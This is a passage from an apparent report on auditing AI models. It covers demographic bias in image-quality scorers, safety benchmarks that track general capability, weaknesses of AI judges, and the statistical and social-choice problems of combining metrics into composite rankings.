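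Some of this could come from the generators. The researchers had to search for noise that produced a Black or Asian doctor, and any disturbance might push such a picture back towards the generator's usual output. But when they reversed the method to lower the score, people who weren't white mostly stayed that way, which a general drift would not explain. The classifier is a weaker point because it used CLIP's representations of real portraits to assign each picture to the closest of eight race and gender groups. The result for CLIP as a scorer therefore depends on CLIP for both scoring and classifying the pictures.

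The researchers also scored existing pictures without changing them. They used three collections of matched images, in which the people differ in race or gender while the rest of the picture stays nearly the same. For each scorer, collection and prompt, they fitted this equation:

score = β₀ + β₁ × race + β₂ × gender + β₃ × (race × gender) + error

If a scorer measured only quality and prompt alignment, β₁, β₂ and β₃ should be close to zero for neutral prompts, but many differed clearly from zero. On average, 27 of each scorer's 30 largest gender gaps came from prompts about jobs. These gaps partly matched American employment. Men scored higher in jobs that mostly men do, but also in a substantial number of jobs that mostly women do, whereas women did not score higher in jobs that mostly men do. The job effects were weaker in one of the collections, perhaps because uniforms and backgrounds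 supplied other clues.

The race results help to distinguish a stereotype from a general preference. HPS and ImageReward ranked white people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even for words such as "dishonest". A scorer that only associated white people with good qualities would have ranked them lower for bad ones. VQAScore did this, ranking white people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. An auditor would therefore need different corrections for HPS and VQAScore, because a preference that applies to every prompt can be mistaken for quality, while one that depends on the wording can be mistaken for prompt alignment.

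### Skin tone on synthetic and real faces

A later study seems to point the other way. In *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, Xu (2026) took 54 faces generated by SDXL and 210 real photographs and changed only the lightness of the skin. Each picture had seven versions, from 15 units darker to 15 units lighter on a standard lightness scale, and Xu scored them all with the neutral prompt "a photo".

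Xu's "asymmetry" is negative if darker versions score higher than lighter ones, and positive if they score lower. Xu also simulated a developer who keeps the highest-scoring of four pictures, and measured how far this shifted the average skin tone. The shift is in degrees, on a scale where lower numbers mean darker skin.

| Scorer | Asymmetry, synthetic faces | Asymmetry, real faces | Shift from selection, synthetic | Shift from selection, real |
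|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION Aesthetics | −0.211 | +0.032 | −26.1° | +0.2°* |
| PickScore | −0.051* | −0.008* | −5.2° | −3.2° |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027 | +0.0022 | −14.3° | +4.3° |
| ImageReward | +0.014* | +0.016* | −0.2°* | −1.3°* |

\* Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

On synthetic faces, LAION Aesthetics appeared to favour dark skin strongly. On real faces, the effect was much smaller and in the opposite direction. The original photograph usually scored higher than both lighter and darker versions. As a control, Xu applied the same change in lightness to everything except the skin, and scores fell by about as much. The scorer therefore mainly penalised alterations to the picture, which Xu calls a fidelity preference.

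This explanation fits LAION Aesthetics and, less consistently, PickScore, which gave strongly blurred pictures higher scores. It doesn't fit the other two. PickScore's selection effect shrank on real faces but kept its direction, so the reversal isn't general either. HPSv2 shows that a tiny difference in score can have a large effect on selection.

Xu explicitly does not claim to refute Abdel Magid and colleagues, because the two studies change different things. In Abdel Magid and colleagues' matched pairs, the white and Black people differ in hair and facial features as well as skin, while Xu's photographs show the same face throughout. A scorer could be unaffected by the lightness of a given face and still give higher scores to faces that look white. The prompts also differ, and "a photo" can't reveal a bias that appears only with "doctor" or "dishonest". Abdel Magid and colleagues rejected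 skin tone as a stand-in for race, partly because lighting in generated pictures distorts it.

Xu's results raise a question about the matched collections. Because the people in them are synthetic, some of the gaps might shrink in real photographs, and a lightness test can't show which ones. The synthetic result is still relevant to an audit of SDXL, where the scorer would be rating the same kind of faces. The auditor should correct for the effect but not describe it as a general preference for dark skin or assume that it applies to another generator.

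In an audit that Xu summarises, Taylor and colleagues used LAION Aesthetics to score about 1.2 billion existing images and concluded that it measures photorealism more than beauty. Because they scored existing images instead of changing the pixels of one face, they could also see that filtering at a commonly used threshold kept a disproportionate share of images whose captions mention women and removed many that mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

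### Safety scores that follow capability

In language models, the hidden property is often general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how closely scores on safety benchmarks follow it. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning and put the results of each test on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these results that varied most across the models. This sum was each model's capability score, and it captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

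A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For all the safety scores, a higher number means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people would prefer | 0.787 |
| BBQ, clear questions | Bias, when the text gives the answer | 0.768 |
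| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 0.332 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting requests designed to bypass safeguards | −0.314 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias, when the text doesn't give the answer | −0.373 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. By this measure, TruthfulQA is as much a capability test as they are. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely tied to capability or to the computing power used for training. A developer could train a larger model, score higher on these benchmarks and advertise the result as progress on safety. The paper's title refers to this practice. MT-Bench belongs to research on value alignment, where it is especially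 easy to assume that two names refer to two different properties (the "jangle fallacy").

What BBQ measures depends on which half of its questions is used. A model needs only reading comprehension to answer when the text states who committed a crime, but it has to avoid guessing from a stereotype when the text doesn't. BBQ includes the questions with stated answers only for contrast, yet Ren and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has reported scores on them as a safety result.

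The formula can matter as much as the questions. Researchers often measure calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, with the Brier score, for which lower is better. The score is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the calibration part of the Brier score is zero for each, and their scores of 0.24 and 0.09 differ only because of accuracy. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.201 for an error measure that uses only the calibration part. An audit that reports accuracy and the Brier score as separate dimensions is close to reporting accuracy twice.

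A safety property can still matter when its benchmark score correlates highly with capability. A model that knows more may repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits its users whatever the reason. But the score then adds little to a capability ranking and can't show that a developer did anything specifically for safety. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, since random scores would also have one.

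More recent studies support the general concern but complicate the measurements. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to act unsafely as agents, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general capability. This fits Ren and colleagues' results, in which scores on tests of moral knowledge correlated with capability but scores on two tests of behaviour did not. Ren and colleagues warn against treating this pattern as a rule without measuring each benchmark.

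Wang and colleagues ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model classifies records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. Specificity, the share of safe records that the model correctly labels as safe, correlated at only 0.16. Both scores were computed from the same answers, so whether R-Judge "measures capability" depends on which score is used.

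R-Judge's official score, F1, has a more basic flaw because it doesn't directly reward recognising safe records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 2π ÷ (1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 52.7%, so the program would score 0.690. That is higher than the scores of five of the 21 models with valid results, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Such a program is quick to run and shows how much of a score can be earned without any judgment.

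Capability can also lower a safety score. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its separate record of refusals doesn't affect the score, so an agent that tries the task and fails looks as safe as one that refuses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of safe records as safe. Wang and colleagues did not establish how many of its failures on AgentHarm were refusals.

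Correlations from a few models can also be misleading. Across seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The seven-model result was weak evidence to begin with, since its rough 95% interval runs from −0.94 to +0.22.

### Vision-language models as judges

The vision-language models that rate pictures in benchmarks such as TRIG-Bench and Qwen-Image-Bench have blind spots and biases of their own. *Ask Me Again Differently* (Malik, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025) tested five vision-language models for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, and found substantial bias in all of them. The results depended on how the question was worded, so an auditor should ask the rating model the same question in several ways.

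In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges notice errors. They spoiled good pictures, for instance by changing the colour of an object or pointing a shadow towards the light, and people checked that each change should lower the score. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5.

| How the judge rates pictures | Errors missed, range over four judges |
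|---|---|
| One picture, overall score | 46–55% |
| One picture, separate score for each criterion | 33–47% |
| Two pictures side by side, overall choice | 32–36% |
| Two pictures side by side, choice for each criterion | 18–26% |

Violations of physics were the hardest errors to detect. Sometimes a judge mentioned the error in its written explanation but didn't change its score. More reasoning time didn't reliably help.

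Comparing two pictures looks clearly better, but the judges often preferred one when both were equally good. The researchers included pairs in which one picture had been changed harmlessly, and judges comparing these criterion by criterion called a tie in fewer than one case in five. Some of their success with real errors may therefore come from favouring unedited pictures, much as LAION Aesthetics did in Xu's study. Khan and colleagues recommend side-by-side comparison with explicit criteria, and human review for fine detail and physics.

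Another test of a metric is whether it agrees with people, and this test is harder to pass outside the cultures that dominate the training data. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people from ten countries rate 3,637 pictures of scenes from their own cultures, such as weddings and religious ceremonies. The best automatic metric had a correlation of 0.31 with their ratings of prompt alignment, not far below the correlation of 0.38 between human raters. For image quality, the same metric's correlation was only 0.17, and that of DeQA, a model trained specifically to judge image quality, was close to zero.

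The pictures often left out things that the prompt implied but didn't mention, such as the sacred fire at a Hindu wedding. A metric that checks only the words of the prompt can't detect these omissions. When the researchers gave one judge the detailed guidelines they had written for people, its correlation rose only from 0.30 to 0.32.

A metric can also measure less than its name suggests. In *Harm is not Universal*, Xu, Thieme and colleagues (2026) asked disability experts to check 2,400 generated pictures that two leading toxicity detectors had rated safe. The experts judged 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of the pictures of people with dwarfism to be harmful. The harmful pictures included blind people wearing blindfolds and adults with dwarfism drawn as fantasy characters. But the study's list of harms for dwarfism includes leaving out a person with dwarfism whom the prompt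 requested. Most audits would record that as a failure of prompt alignment, so an audit that added this toxicity score without changing its categories would count the omission twice.

### Checks an auditor can run

Matched images give the most direct test of a scorer. The auditor collects pairs of images that differ only in one attribute, such as gender, scores both images in each pair, and averages the differences. Suppose 200 pairs have an average difference of 0.02 in favour of men, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.05 ÷ √200, or about 0.007, so the gap is well established. The prompts should include jobs and both positive and negative descriptions, since some biases appear only with particular words.

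If software creates the pairs, the auditor also needs a control edit that leaves the attribute alone, such as Xu's change to the background. Some attributes don't allow a clean test. When Xu stretched and narrowed people's bodies, the scores followed the amount of distortion and had almost no relation to body width. Xu suggests using this kind of test only when the edit leaves the rest of the picture intact and adds no visible damage, and the auditor can measure the attribute reliably.

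Running the same test on real photographs and synthetic pictures shows whether a result is limited to one kind of image. If the gap appears in both, the scorer probably responds to the attribute itself. If it appears only in synthetic pictures, the auditor should repeat the test with pictures from each generator in the audit, because a correction calculated for one generator may be wrong for another.

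An auditor can use human ratings to estimate α in Kuchlous and colleagues' definition. People rate a fixed set of pictures on the same scale as the metric, and the auditor compares the average human rating with the average metric score for each group shown. The largest gap is the estimate of α. If it is 0.03, a difference of less than 0.06 between two models might come entirely from which groups they depict. The auditor can then recalculate each model's score, giving every group the same weight. In the programmer example, both models would score 0.31, and the false trade-off would disappear.

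Human ratings also contain bias, as scorers trained on human preferences show. Specific questions, such as whether the doctor is holding a stethoscope, leave less room for bias than a general rating of quality. Raters should also come from several groups, and the groups should rate some of the same pictures. In Nayak and colleagues' study, raters from Asian countries tended to give lower scores, but each country's raters saw different pictures, so the lower scores may reflect worse pictures or stricter raters.

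An auditor can calculate how strongly a safety score correlates with capability and publish the correlation next to the score, as Ren and colleagues recommend. This requires a fairly large set of models, because even with 26, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.60 to 0.91. If the correlation is high, it is fairer to compare models of similar capability or to test one model before and after a safety change. Ren and colleagues warn that researchers often drop such controls once a benchmark becomes popular, so they prefer benchmarks designed to separate safety from capability.

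## Putting unlike measures on one scale and weighting them

A company that has to pick one image generator may want a composite score, a single number that combines scores on several dimensions. To calculate one, an auditor converts the measurements to a common scale, gives each dimension a weight and combines the results. Each step requires a judgment that can change which model ranks first. Statisticians know these problems well from composite indicators, such as rankings of countries by well-being. A standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

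### How the measures differ

| Measure | Unit judged | Type of scale | Better result | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating of prompt alignment | One image | Ordered answers, 1 to 5 | Higher | Raters disagree |
| Toxicity | One image, then a share of all images | Percentage | Lower | Detector errors |
| Gender representation | A set of images | Percentage | Closer to the target | Random variation, prompt wording |
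| Generation time | One image | Seconds | Lower | Differences in hardware |
| Treatment of data workers | A company | Auditor's rating | Higher | Missing disclosure |

How much evidence a score contains depends on whether it applies to a single image, a set of images or a whole company. An auditor who generates 100 images of doctors gets 100 ratings of prompt alignment but only one figure for the share of women. If a rating for labour practices covers the whole company, it can't help anyone choose between two of that company's models.

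The type of scale determines which calculations make sense. Seconds have equal steps and a true zero, so we can say that one model takes twice as long as another. Answers on a five-point scale have an order, but the step from 1 to 2 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. Averaging the answers assumes that the steps are equal.

Direction is easy to fix when less is better, because the auditor can reverse the scale. Representation needs a distance from the target:

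score = 1 − |share − target| ÷ largest possible distance from the target

If 20% of the doctors are women and the target is 50%, the score is 1 − 30/50 = 0.40. If the target is instead the American workforce share of 39.2%, the score is 1 − 19.2/60.8 = 0.68. The composite therefore depends on a disputed choice of target, but a reader who sees only the final number won't know that.

The reliability of each measure is harder to build into the weights. An auditor could give more weight to the more reliable measures, but the OECD handbook warns that this favours whatever is easy to measure. In an audit of image generators, generation time would count for more and privacy for less.

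### What each normalisation discards

Normalisation converts measurements in different units to a common scale. For a measure where more is better, the two most common formulas are:

min-max score = (x − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

z-score = (x − average) ÷ standard deviation

An auditor can also use ranks, use win rates like HEIM's, or sort the results into bands such as "pass" and "fail". Suppose five models produce toxic images at the rates below. All the scores are reversed so that higher is better, and the pass mark is 5%.

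| Model | Toxic images | Min-max | z-score | Win rate | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Pass |
| B | 2% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.75 | Pass |
| C | 3% | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.50 | Pass |
| D | 4% | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.25 | Pass |
| E | 30% | 0.00 | −1.99 | 0.00 | Fail |

Min-max keeps the relative sizes of the gaps but discards the absolute level. A score of 0 means only that a model was the worst of those tested. One extreme result also pushes the other scores closer together, so D scores 0.90 even though it produces four times as many toxic images as A. If E's developer withdraws it, D's score falls from 0.90 to 0 even though D's images haven't changed.

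Like min-max scaling, z-scores discard the absolute level and depend on which models are tested. Unlike min-max scaling, they give every dimension the same standard deviation, but they have no fixed top or bottom, so one extremely low or high result can dominate the composite score.

Extreme values don't distort win rates, because win rates ignore the size of every gap. The 26-percentage-point gap between D and E counts the same as the one-point gap between A and B. Bands ignore all differences within a band and exaggerate differences at its edge. A model at 4.9% passes and one at 5.1% fails, even though the margin of error with 1,000 images is about 1.4 points.

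An auditor can avoid some of these problems by fixing the ends of the scale in advance. If 0% toxic images scores 1 and 20% or more scores 0, then D scores 0.80 whether or not E is included. The auditor has to justify the 20% limit, but readers can see it and dispute it.

### Weighted means and compensation

Let x₁ to xₙ be a model's normalised scores and w₁ to wₙ the weights, which add up to 1. The two usual ways of combining them are:

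weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

In both, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. This is called compensation, and with the arithmetic mean it happens at a constant rate. If quality has a weight of 0.4 and toxicity 0.1, a gain of 0.01 in the quality score cancels a loss of 0.04 in the toxicity score, however bad the toxicity already is. The OECD handbook therefore describes these weights as trade-offs rather than measures of importance.

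The trade-off also depends on the normalisation. Among the five models above, a loss of 0.10 on the min-max toxicity score means 2.9 percentage points more toxic images, but only 0.3 points if model E is removed. People who agree to give toxicity 25% of the weight have therefore agreed on very little unless they also know the scale.

The geometric mean makes low scores harder to offset. In the handbook's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, while another scores 6 on all of them. With equal weights, both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's low scores from 1 to 2 increases its geometric mean by 19%. The same one-point improvement adds 4% for the second country, so a country gains more by improving its weak scores. In 2010, the United Nations switched from the arithmetic to the geometric mean for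 its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, to limit how much a high score in one area could make up for a low score in another.

The geometric mean needs positive scores and a meaningful zero. This rules out z-scores and causes a problem with ratings, because the ranking can depend on how the scale is numbered. Suppose model A averages 5 for prompt alignment and 2 for realism, and model B averages 3.1 for both. Their geometric means are 3.16 and 3.10, so A ranks higher. If the auditor numbers the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the means become 2.00 and 2.10, and B ranks higher.

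Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that no choice of positive weights prevents an arithmetic mean from hiding a serious failure. If a critical dimension has weight w, a system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else has a composite of 1 − w, which is higher than that of a system that scores slightly less than 1 − w on every dimension and fails at none. With a weight of 0.25, for example, the first system scores 0.75 and beats one that scores 0.70 on every dimension. Lonkar concludes that a composite may rank systems that have already met separate minimum standards, but can't replace those standards. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, also treat some failures separately. They score countries on 38 indicators, then apply a penalty to the final score if the government uses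 AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

### Three winners from one set of results

HEIM's published win rates show how much the weights can matter. Here are three of its 26 models on four dimensions, with higher numbers meaning less bias and less toxicity:

| Model | Prompt alignment | Quality | Gender bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 base | 0.514 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
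| DALL-E mini | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The next table combines them in four ways. The weights are in the same order as the columns above.

| Model | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 | Equal weights, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | **0.878** | 0.718 | 0.557 | 0.528 |
| Stable Diffusion v2 base | 0.696 | **0.724** | 0.751 | **0.708** |
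| DALL-E mini | 0.484 | 0.670 | **0.856** | 0.586 |

Each of the three models ranks first among all 26 under one of the arithmetic weightings. An advertising company and a children's book publisher could reasonably buy different generators based on the same results.

With equal weights, DALL-E 2's advantages over Stable Diffusion nearly offset its disadvantages. It is ahead by 0.457 on alignment and 0.16 on quality, a total of 0.617, and behind by 0.56 on gender bias and 0.08 on toxicity, a total of 0.64. If alignment and quality together had 51% of the weight instead of 50%, split equally between them, DALL-E 2 would lead. Stable Diffusion leads only while their combined weight is between about 40% and 51%. Below that range, DALL-E mini leads.

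DALL-E 2's score of 0.10 on gender bias lowers its geometric mean, which ranks eighth among the 26 models. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had the lowest toxicity win rate, 0, so its geometric mean is also 0, although its equal-weight arithmetic mean is 0.528. Some model has to come last on toxicity even if every model is nearly harmless, so the geometric mean is a poor match for win rates unless the auditor sets a floor above zero.

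### Declared weights and actual influence

Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) gives the example of a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. It measures each dimension's influence by its squared correlation with the final score. If the three are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications have an influence of 0.778, compared with 0.016 for each of the others. Publications decide the ranking because they vary more.

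Converting everything to z-scores fixes this, but correlated dimensions can still have more influence than the others because they pull the total in the same direction. If teaching and administration now have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and none with publications, each has an influence of 0.657, compared with 0.227 for publications. Paruolo and colleagues call declared weights "little more than cosmetic" in cases like the 2009 Human Development Index, where the weights of four indicators ranged from 11% to 33% but the indicators were so closely correlated that all four had roughly equal influence.

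HEIM has both problems. Across the 26 models, the quality win rates have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the alignment win rates only 0.20, so quality has more influence under equal weights. Alignment and reasoning share a metric and have a correlation of about 0.75, so adding reasoning to the composite at full weight would partly count alignment twice. The OECD handbook cautions against automatically removing every correlated measure. Two measures can move together and still describe different things, so the auditor has to look at what each one measures.

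A measure can also give higher scores to worse outputs. *A Multi-Dimensional Quality Scoring Framework for Decentralized LLM Inference* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combined several scores for language-model answers and compared the combined score with a reference measure of quality on 2,000 samples.

| Score | Correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| Composite with the default weights | 0.513 |
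| Composite with equal weights | 0.447 |
| Best single scorer | 0.754 |
| Composite without two unreliable dimensions | 0.760 |

The two removed dimensions were the match between question and answer, and agreement between scorers. Both correlated negatively with the reference overall, although their correlations were weakly positive on summaries. The improved composite barely beats the best single scorer and is slightly worse on a rank correlation (0.800 compared with 0.806). Combining more measures therefore did little for accuracy, even after the improvement.

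This kind of pruning is reasonable when every score is supposed to estimate the same thing. But an audit should not drop privacy because models that protect privacy produce less attractive pictures, since that negative correlation is a finding about the models rather than a fault in the measure.

### Who sets the weights

No calculation can determine how much toxicity to accept for a gain in image quality. The OECD handbook calls weights value judgments whichever method produces them, and points out that equal weights are a choice too. Weighting every measure equally can also give the dimensions unequal weights. If an audit has six measures of quality and one of privacy, quality gets six times the weight of privacy.

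The handbook describes several ways of asking people:

- **Budget allocation.** Experts divide, say, 100 points among the dimensions. This works for up to about 10 or 12 dimensions, but experts may give points to whatever needs urgent attention and not to what matters most.
- **Pairwise comparison.** People say which of two dimensions matters more and by how much, and a calculation turns the answers into weights. It reveals inconsistent answers but needs many comparisons.
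- **Conjoint analysis.** People choose between complete cases, such as a sharper generator with more bias and a duller one with less. The weights come from their choices, which suits the fact that weights are trade-offs.

The weighting method affects the result. The handbook applied several methods to a ranking of 23 countries by technology, and South Korea came fifth with equal weights but second with pairwise comparison. It also matters who is consulted on the weights. The OECD consulted an expert group for its index of fiscal advocacy, but experts on image generation may care less about stereotypes than the people depicted do. An audit for a particular use should at least consult the users and the people depicted.

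Another method, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. This makes it hard for countries to complain that the weights are unfair, and in some policy settings it respects national priorities. In an AI audit, it would let the developer of a biased model give bias almost no weight. Lonkar instead asks for the weights to be fixed before anyone sees the test results.

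An auditor can also let readers choose the weights. The OECD's Better Life Index covers 11 dimensions of well-being, from housing to work-life balance, and visitors to its website give each one a weight from 0 to 5. This suits an audit with many kinds of users, as long as the audit's website also shows the separate scores.

### Testing the ranking against other choices

The OECD handbook recommends recalculating the ranking with other reasonable weights, normalisations and formulas, and with individual measures left out. Uncertainty analysis shows how far each rank moves, and sensitivity analysis shows which choice is responsible. The auditor can then report a range of ranks for a model, such as second to seventh, instead of a single rank.

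Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz (2016), in *Rank-optimal weighting*, searched for the weights that rank a given country as high as possible. They found that 19 of the 36 countries in the 2014 Better Life Index could come first. On the four HEIM dimensions above, six of the 26 models could come first: the three in the table, minDALL-E, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 and the strong version of Safe Stable Diffusion. The other 20 can't come first with any weights, a useful result because it doesn't depend on anyone's values.

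Some of those first-place rankings require extreme weights. DALL-E mini comes first if toxicity has all the weight, and many of the countries reached their best position with several weights at zero. Lorenz and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum weight for every dimension, since a composite that ignores most of its dimensions doesn't serve its purpose.

Other rankings hardly move when the weights change. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, varied its two largest weights by five percentage points. The rank correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.99, and it was 0.995 with equal weights. Switching to the geometric mean moved countries by an average of 1.13 places. In HEIM, by contrast, a shift of one percentage point in weight changes the equal-weight winner. An auditor therefore has to use the actual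 results to test how much the weights matter.

Sampling error also carries through to the composite. If the errors in the separate scores are independent and have standard errors s₁ to sₙ, then:

standard error of the arithmetic mean = √(w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … + wₙ²sₙ²)

If four dimensions have equal weights, and the standard error is 0.05 for representation and 0.01 for each of the others, the composite has a standard error of 0.013. The 95% margin for the difference between two such models is then about 0.037. That is six times the equal-weight gap between Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2, so with errors of this size the two would be statistically tied.

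A ranking can stay the same under every version of the calculation and still be wrong, for example if they all use a toxicity detector that misses violence.

### Latent-factor scales

A latent-factor method estimates a hidden property from the pattern of many scores, so nobody has to choose the weights by hand. Epoch AI, a research group, uses this approach to combine about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale of capability. Each model has one number for its capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The relationship is an S-shaped curve. A standard curve of this kind is:

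expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

With a slope of 2, a model should score 50% if its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 88% if its capability is one unit higher, and 12% if it is one unit lower. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the expected scores fit the published ones as closely as possible.

This method solves two problems that a weighted mean can't. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because overlapping results link the benchmarks. The method also accounts for the way a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near 0% or 100%. Epoch AI acknowledges that a single number oversimplifies capability, and that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without improving it elsewhere.

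A single score works reasonably well for capability because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as Ren and colleagues found with chat models. The ethics dimensions aren't correlated in this way. In HEIM, the correlation between win rates for gender bias and toxicity is only about 0.14, which is indistinguishable from zero with just 26 models. Models that follow prompts better also tend to have lower win rates for gender bias, so a factor based mostly on alignment and reasoning could give the gender bias win rate a negative weight, which would lower a model's score for being less biased.

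There is also a conceptual difference, which Lorenz and colleagues describe as one between reflective and formative measures. Test scores are reflective if they are all signs of one underlying ability. Removing one of 40 tests then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't change what it estimates. Well-being is formative because health, income and safety together make up what people mean by it. Ethics is also formative. Privacy, fair pay and freedom from stereotypes don't need a common cause, and removing privacy from an ethics score changes what the score measures.

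Statistical weights are risky for formative measures because they favour indicators that correlate with one another. The OECD handbook notes that factor analysis minimises the contribution of indicators that don't move with the rest, and that it can't produce weights if the indicators are uncorrelated. A rare but serious harm, such as revealing medical records, might not correlate with the other indicators and so get almost no weight.

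Some ethics measures may still share a cause. If the same safety training reduces sexual, violent and hateful images, one factor could summarise all three measures, provided the auditor checks that it fits the data. The audit could then treat that factor as a single toxicity dimension, while people decide how much weight it should have relative to privacy or representation.

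## Ranking models when the dimensions disagree

A weighted mean combines scores measured in different units, so its result depends on how the auditor normalises them. An auditor can avoid normalisation by using only the order of the models on each metric. Each metric then works like a voter in an election, with the models as candidates, and the auditor needs a rule for combining the rankings. Social choice theory is the study of such rules.

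### Three ways to combine the votes

- **Pairwise majority** compares two models at a time. Model A beats model B if A does better on more metrics than B does.
- **Borda count** gives each model points for its place on each metric. With n models, first place earns n − 1 points, second place n − 2, and last place 0. The model with the most points wins.
- **Mean win rate** is a model's win rate averaged over the metrics.

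The last two give the same order when there are no ties and every model has a score on every metric. A model in place r beats n − r of the n − 1 other models, and n − r is also its number of Borda points. Over m metrics, therefore:

mean win rate = Borda points ÷ (m × (n − 1))

The divisor is the same for every model, so it can't change the order.

Pairwise majority can choose a different winner from the Borda count. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people vote on colours, which applies equally to three models ranked on five metrics. On two metrics, Red comes first, Green second and Blue third. On the other three, Blue comes first, Red second and Green third. Red gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7 Borda points, Blue gets 6 and Green 2. Red wins the Borda count, but Blue wins under pairwise majority because it beats both Red and Green on three of the five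 metrics.

If the auditor removes Green, Blue has 3 points and Red has 2, so Blue wins. The Borda order of Red and Blue therefore depends on whether the auditor tests Green, which is worse than Red on every metric.

### Arrow's theorem for metrics and models

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can meet five reasonable conditions at once. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, apply the theorem to benchmarks with at least two metrics and three models. In their setting, the conditions are:

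- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings, however much the metrics disagree.
- **Social ordering.** The result is a coherent ranking. If A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C.
- **Weak Pareto.** If A does better than B on every metric, A ranks above B overall.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single metric always decides the overall order, whatever the other metrics show.
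- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of A and B depends only on how each metric orders those two, and not on how any other model does.

Borda count and mean win rate fail the last condition, as Green's effect on Red and Blue shows. Pairwise majority meets it but doesn't always produce a coherent ranking. Ranking the models by accuracy alone is coherent and stable, but it makes accuracy a dictator, since the other dimensions have no effect on the ranking.

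The theorem covers only rules that use the order of the models and no other information. It does not cover averaging raw scores, but averaging requires scores that an auditor can sensibly add together.

### A cycle among three language models

Gordienko and colleagues looked for incoherent rankings in HELM's results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models that covers 57 subjects. In Formal Logic, three models came in a different order on each of three metrics:

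| Metric | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. The pairwise majorities form a cycle, so whichever model an auditor puts first, another beats it on two of the three metrics. Borda count also produces a tie, with 3 points for each model.

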